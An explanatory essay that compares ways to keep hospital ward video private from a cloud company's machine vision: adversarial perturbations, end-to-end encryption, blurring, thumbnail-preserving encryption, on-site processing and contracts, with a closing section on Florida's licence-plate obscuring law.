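The patients have the least control over the video, because they can change only what they wear. The hospital owns the camera, so it can alter, encrypt or erase anything before the video leaves the building. The company controls every copy it receives.

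The reader could be a curious employee, an intruder on the company's servers, or the company itself, which may want to profit from the data. Tajik, Gunasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Balancing Image Privacy and Usability with Thumbnail-Preserving Encryption*, list the same threats to photographs stored in the cloud. A perturbation leaves the picture clear to people, so it gives no protection against an employee who watches the video and can't be the ward's only protection.

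The harm from one successful reading depends on what it reveals. If software counts the occupied beds, the harm is small, but recognising a single face can reveal that a particular person was a patient on a psychiatric ward.

### Two methods for stored photographs

Rajabi, Bobba and colleagues (2021), in *On the (Im)Practicality of Adversarial Perturbation for Image Privacy*, set out what people would need from a perturbation that protects their photographs in cloud storage:

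- It works without any knowledge of the provider's model. Users can't query the model and don't even know which classes it recognises.
- People can recognise the altered pictures and browse them without restoring them first.
- Users can recover the original with little or no visible loss, but the provider can't.
- It needs little computing power and no large training set.
- The data needed for recovery takes up little space, however many pictures there are.
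- It works with existing services and without the provider's help.

A ward camera also needs speed, because nurses have to see a fall as it happens.

Rajabi and colleagues built two methods to meet these requirements, both aimed at face recognition. The first, universal ensemble perturbation (UEP), computes one pattern δ using three small networks, each trained on only ten celebrities. This took 200 photographs and about 13 hours on a desktop computer. The program then adds the same pattern to every picture:

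$$x' = \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\left(\mathrm{arctanh}(2x-1) + \beta\delta\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here x is a pixel value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength. With βδ = 0.5, a value of 0.80 rises to 0.92, but 0.98 rises only to 0.99. Adding 0.5 directly would push both past 1, and clipping would then set both to 1, losing the original values. With this formula, the user can subtract the pattern to restore the picture. The restored pictures had an average SSIM of 0.99.

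Clarifai, a commercial service, recognised 87.25% of the faces in the original photographs, 37% at β = 2 and fewer than 6% at β = 3. But even at β = 5, it detected a face in 98% of cases. The company could therefore still count patients on a ward and follow their movements without knowing who they were.

The second method, k-randomised transparent image overlays (k-RTIO), needs no network. It works as follows:

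1. A secret key and the photograph's name select k pictures, usually three or four, from a stored set of 30.
2. The program cuts each of these into blocks and shuffles them in an order that also depends on the key.
3. It averages the shuffled pictures into an overlay V and blends this with the original I:

$$I' = \alpha I + (1-\alpha)V$$

When α, the weight given to the original image, is 0.45, an original pixel value of 200 and an overlay value of 100 blend to 0.45 × 200 + 0.55 × 100 = 145. Anyone with the key can recreate the overlay and recover the original value by calculating (145 − 55) / 0.45 = 200. Without the key, there are more than 10³¹ possible overlays to consider, even in a small version with ten stored pictures and 12 blocks. With small blocks and α at or below 0.45, Clarifai recognised fewer than 7% of the faces it had recognised in the originals.

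Rajabi and colleagues report success rates above 85% for UEP and above 90% for k-RTIO against face recognition models they had no access to. These are good results, but the team didn't test whether viewers could recognise the altered pictures, and calls for user studies. At α = 0.45, more than half of what viewers see is overlay, which could matter to a nurse checking whether a patient has turned pale. The nurse's software could remove the overlay, but that would also magnify compression errors, so that an error of 5 levels would grow to 11.

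### How the provider can remove the pattern

UEP is vulnerable because it uses one pattern for many pictures. If the provider takes the median of each pixel across a set of altered photographs, the faces largely cancel out and the pattern remains. Rajabi and colleagues found that ten photographs were enough to do this. Blending the inverted pattern into the pictures raised Clarifai's recognition rate from under 6% to about 70%.

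With a fixed camera, every frame shows the same room, so the median over a few hours would contain both the room and the pattern. Subtracting that median from a frame would leave whatever had moved, which on a ward is mostly people.

k-RTIO resists the median method because every photograph gets its own overlay. In video, though, a new overlay for each frame would flicker badly, and the provider could average it away. Rajabi and colleagues found that blending in more pictures makes the overlay look like random noise, and that it then stops working. With three pictures per frame, averaging one second of video at 25 frames per second has the same effect as blending in 75. A patient lying still would probably reappear, though with less contrast.

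Retraining helped the provider less. A classifier trained on k-RTIO pictures reached 32.1% accuracy on them, compared with 68.5% on ordinary ones. But Rajabi and colleagues acknowledge that neither method has a provable guarantee, and that a provider can also use information outside the picture, such as where and when someone shared it. On the ward, the account name and camera label may already reveal the hospital and department.

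### Are protective perturbations ready for use?

*Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews how far protective perturbations have progressed from laboratory experiments to tests on outside systems or people, and then to sustained use. It found that most tests still use opponents who adapt little or not at all, and that there is little evidence from outside controlled benchmarks. None of the 34 methods it lists against AI editing and imitation has evidence of sustained use.

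The methods closest to the ward case are privacy filters, which alter pictures before they reach a recognition system. The survey's table lists where each filter runs, such as on the user's device, but not how thoroughly anyone has tested it. This research is also narrow, since 38 of the 43 filters in the table target conventional face recognition. Hiding a patient's identity still leaves events visible, such as a fall or an hour in which nobody came.

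To protect live video, a ward camera would need a method that runs in real time and also works against commercial recognition services. *A Survey on Facial Image Privacy Preservation in Cloud-Based Services* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) names some methods that can run in real time, such as Diff-Privacy, which alters faces with a diffusion model, and others that work against commercial services, such as TIP-IM, which adds a mask of noise to the face. It lists no method in both groups.

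Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers stop promising absolute prevention and measure, among other things, how much a protection adds to the cost of analyzing an image. This makes sense for millions of holiday photographs, where a small extra cost per picture could make mass analysis unprofitable. It makes less sense for images from a hospital ward, because an intruder looking for one patient may be willing to pay the extra cost.

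### Encryption and access control

With end-to-end encryption, the camera encrypts the video with a key that only the nurses' devices hold. The company stores and forwards data that it can't read, and the nurses see the original picture. The protection doesn't depend on which vision model the company has, so even with a much better model in ten years, the company would still need the key to analyze the video.

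Ordinary cloud encryption is weaker because the provider often has a key too. Ring (2026), Amazon's camera company, says it receives a copy of the keys, uses them in a secure enclave (an isolated computing environment) for features such as video search, and deletes its copy after 24 hours. Mozilla Foundation's *Ring Doorbell Pro Privacy Review* points out that Ring's default encryption protects against outsiders but not against Ring. According to Consumer Reports, neither Ring nor Amazon can view the video when end-to-end encryption is switched on.

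Ring says that turning on end-to-end encryption disables several features, including shared users, live viewing on several phones at once and person detection. A hospital ward with several nurses would need the first two, but their loss is a limit of Ring's product rather than of encryption, because a system can give each nurse's device the key. Losing person detection is harder to avoid, since a company that can't see the video can't analyse it for the hospital.

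Access control determines who gets the key. The hospital can log every viewing and remove a nurse's access when they leave. But once a device has decrypted the video, software on that device can read it, and someone can film the screen with a phone. A perturbation has an advantage because it stays in the picture after decryption.

This advantage matters most when whoever runs the machine vision is also one of the viewers. Anyone can subscribe to a football stream and run a detector on it, so encryption can't keep out betting software while admitting fans. Public photographs have the same problem, and *Image Privacy Protection* (Wen, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) notes that encrypting a whole photograph defeats the purpose of sharing it. On the ward, the nurses and the company are different parties, so encryption can admit the nurses and keep out the company.

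### Blurring, erasing and thumbnails

Redaction removes information from the picture, often including what nurses need. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) observe in *Visual Content Privacy Protection* that hiding something from people tends to hide it from machines too, but not the other way round.

Redaction doesn't always prevent identification. Tajik and colleagues cite research in which software identified people from mildly blurred or pixelated faces when other pictures of them were available. Even covering the face completely may not be enough if the software has labelled pictures of the same person.

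The *Privacy-Aware Camera 2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a camera that removes all of a person's pixels from each frame and sends the cloud only data on the person's pose and behaviour, from which the cloud reconstructs an anonymous scene. Because the camera never sends the removed pixels, nobody can recover a face from them. But the camera has to find each person first, and a patient it misses stays visible. The system would also be wrong for the ward, because the company would receive the behaviour data that the hospital wants to withhold.

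Thumbnail-preserving encryption combines encryption with pixelation. The method of Tajik and colleagues divides the picture into square blocks and scrambles the values in each block without changing their sum. Suppose two pixels have the values 100 and 200. There are 211 pairs of values between 0 and 255 that add up to 300, and the key determines which pair replaces them. Anyone who has the key can recover the exact original, while other people can make out only the thumbnail, a coarse mosaic of block averages.

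Tajik and colleagues prove that the encrypted picture reveals nothing beyond the thumbnail if the scrambling runs for enough rounds, though they couldn't calculate how many rounds practical block sizes need. The proof doesn't limit what a future model might infer from the thumbnail.

One study tested thumbnails on 200 people who knew the television series *Friends*, and gave another 100 people the original pictures. Each thumbnail was the largest at which Google's vision service could no longer recognise faces or objects, and none was more than 64 pixels wide. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants who saw the thumbnails scored 0.78 at naming the characters and 0.85 at matching pictures to descriptions. Those who saw the originals scored 0.87 and 0.92. People can therefore still understand much of what is in pictures that this service could not recognise. But the study used a single service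 from 2019 or earlier, and the participants already knew the faces, as a nurse on a first shift would not.

Different pictures can also have the same thumbnail, as Xie, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Security Analysis of Thumbnail-Preserving Image Encryption and a New Framework*. Their solution preserves a second quantity in each block, such as the geometric mean. This makes pictures easier to tell apart but also gives the provider more information.

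For the ward, ordinary encryption is better. The nurses would have the key anyway, so the thumbnail would only give the company something to analyse. Lossy video compression would also change the scrambled values and prevent exact recovery.

### Keeping the video on site

The hospital could avoid the cloud. *SneakPeek* (2025) reports that many care facilities already have their own small computing clusters, because delay, cost and privacy rule out a remote cloud. *Edge Deep Learning in Computer Vision and Medical Diagnostics* (2026) also recommends local processing to keep patient data inside the hospital's network.

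The system in *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* (2026) runs on a single-board computer. It detects objects, uses a local language model to describe what happened, and sends out only a text alert. Nurses would still need a video link inside the building. The alert can also be sensitive, for example if it says the patient in bed 4 has fallen.

*A Survey on Video Analytics in Cloud-Edge-Terminal Collaborative Systems* (2025) notes that limited computing power and energy restrict the models such devices can run. The hospital also has to secure and maintain the equipment itself. *CoSense-LLM* (2025) suggests monitoring breathing and movement on wards by radio instead of video, which avoids the privacy problem but leaves nurses without a video feed.

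### Contracts

A contract can forbid the company to analyse the video and require it to delete old copies, which no perturbation can do. European data protection law (GDPR) treats raw surveillance footage as personal data. *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* states that sending this footage to a cloud company requires a legal basis and a data-processing agreement, and that many deployments don't meet all the requirements. But a contract doesn't physically stop an employee or an intruder from misusing the video, and the hospital may never find out about a violation.

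The table compares these options for the ward.

| Safeguard | Can nurses watch? | Can they recover the original? | Cost to the hospital | Works with existing cloud services? | Guarantee against the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Yes, perhaps with visible noise | With some methods | Very low to very high | Usually, if it survives compression | None |
| End-to-end encryption | Yes, with the key | Yes | Low | Only if the service supports it | Strong, as long as the key stays secret |
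| Blurring | Partly | No | Low | Yes | None |
| Erasing people at the camera | Only a substitute scene | No | Special camera or software | Needs its own system | Only for the erased pixels |
| Thumbnail-preserving encryption | Yes, with the key | Yes | High | For photographs, not compressed video | Reveals only the thumbnail |
| Processing on site | Yes, inside the hospital | Yes | Equipment and staff | Replaces them | Strong, as long as the video stays inside |
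| Contract | Yes | Yes | Low | Yes | A legal promise |

Perturbation and blurring are the only technical safeguards in the table whose success depends on which model the company uses. For the ward, end-to-end encryption or on-site processing is clearly better than a perturbation, and the hospital could combine either with a contract.

### Silent alarms and false confidence

Protection against machine vision also affects software that helps patients. *SneakPeek* gives the example of a system that watches how patients move and alerts staff if an elderly person is unsteady or falls. A perturbation that works on unknown detectors could also fool this system. The hospital could run the system on the original video before adding the perturbation, but that would require computing power on site.

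Accessibility tools run on the viewer's device. A relative with poor sight might use software to describe the video, and that software would receive the perturbed picture.

Encryption can also disable such features. Ring's older end-to-end mode turns off video descriptions and the recognition of familiar faces, but Ring tells users this in advance. With a perturbed video, an alarm may stay silent or a description tool may describe an empty bed with no sign of error, and staff may not learn of a fall until the person has been on the floor for an hour.

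A hospital that trusts a perturbation too much may share video that it would otherwise have kept private. Suppose it uploads 1,000 recordings and the perturbation protects 95% of them, leaving 50 that software can read. That is 950 fewer than if the hospital had uploaded them all unprotected, but 50 more than if it had uploaded none.

### When hiding from a camera is illegal

Putting an adversarial pattern on a car may be illegal, even if people can still read the number plate. Florida has banned "license plate obscuring devices" since 1 October 2025. The statute, published by the Florida Senate as *License plate obscuring device prohibited; penalties* (2025), covers manual, electronic or mechanical vehicle devices that switch or hide plates, or that interfere with the "legibility, angular visibility, or detectability" of a plate's main details or with the ability to record them. Buying or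 possessing one is a second-degree misdemeanour, making or selling one is a first-degree misdemeanour, and using one to help commit a crime or escape arrest for it is a third-degree felony.

A printed sticker may not count as a device, but the law that created this ban also changed an older rule on coatings, coverings and other material on or around a plate. Under the Florida House of Representatives' *An act relating to offenses involving motor vehicles* (2025), knowingly breaking the older rule is now a second-degree misdemeanour instead of a noncriminal traffic infraction. The maximum penalty is 60 days in jail and a $500 fine, according to FPCA's *Navigating Floridas License Plate Visibility Statutes* (2025).

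A pattern that stops a camera from finding a plate plausibly interferes with the plate's "detectability", even if a police officer can read it easily. The case is less clear if the camera records the plate sharply but the software misreads it. *Obscured License Plates* (Kerner, 2025), further guidance to police from the head of Florida's motor vehicle department, covers plate frames, not adversarial patterns. WIOD's *Florida Officials Clarify New License Plate Obscuring Law* (2025) reports that the department mentioned automated readers as well as police, which suggests it takes machine reading into account.

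These rules don't apply to a hospital that alters its own video. But if nurses can still recognise the patients, the altered video is presumably still personal data under European law, so the hospital would need the same legal basis and processing agreement as for the original.
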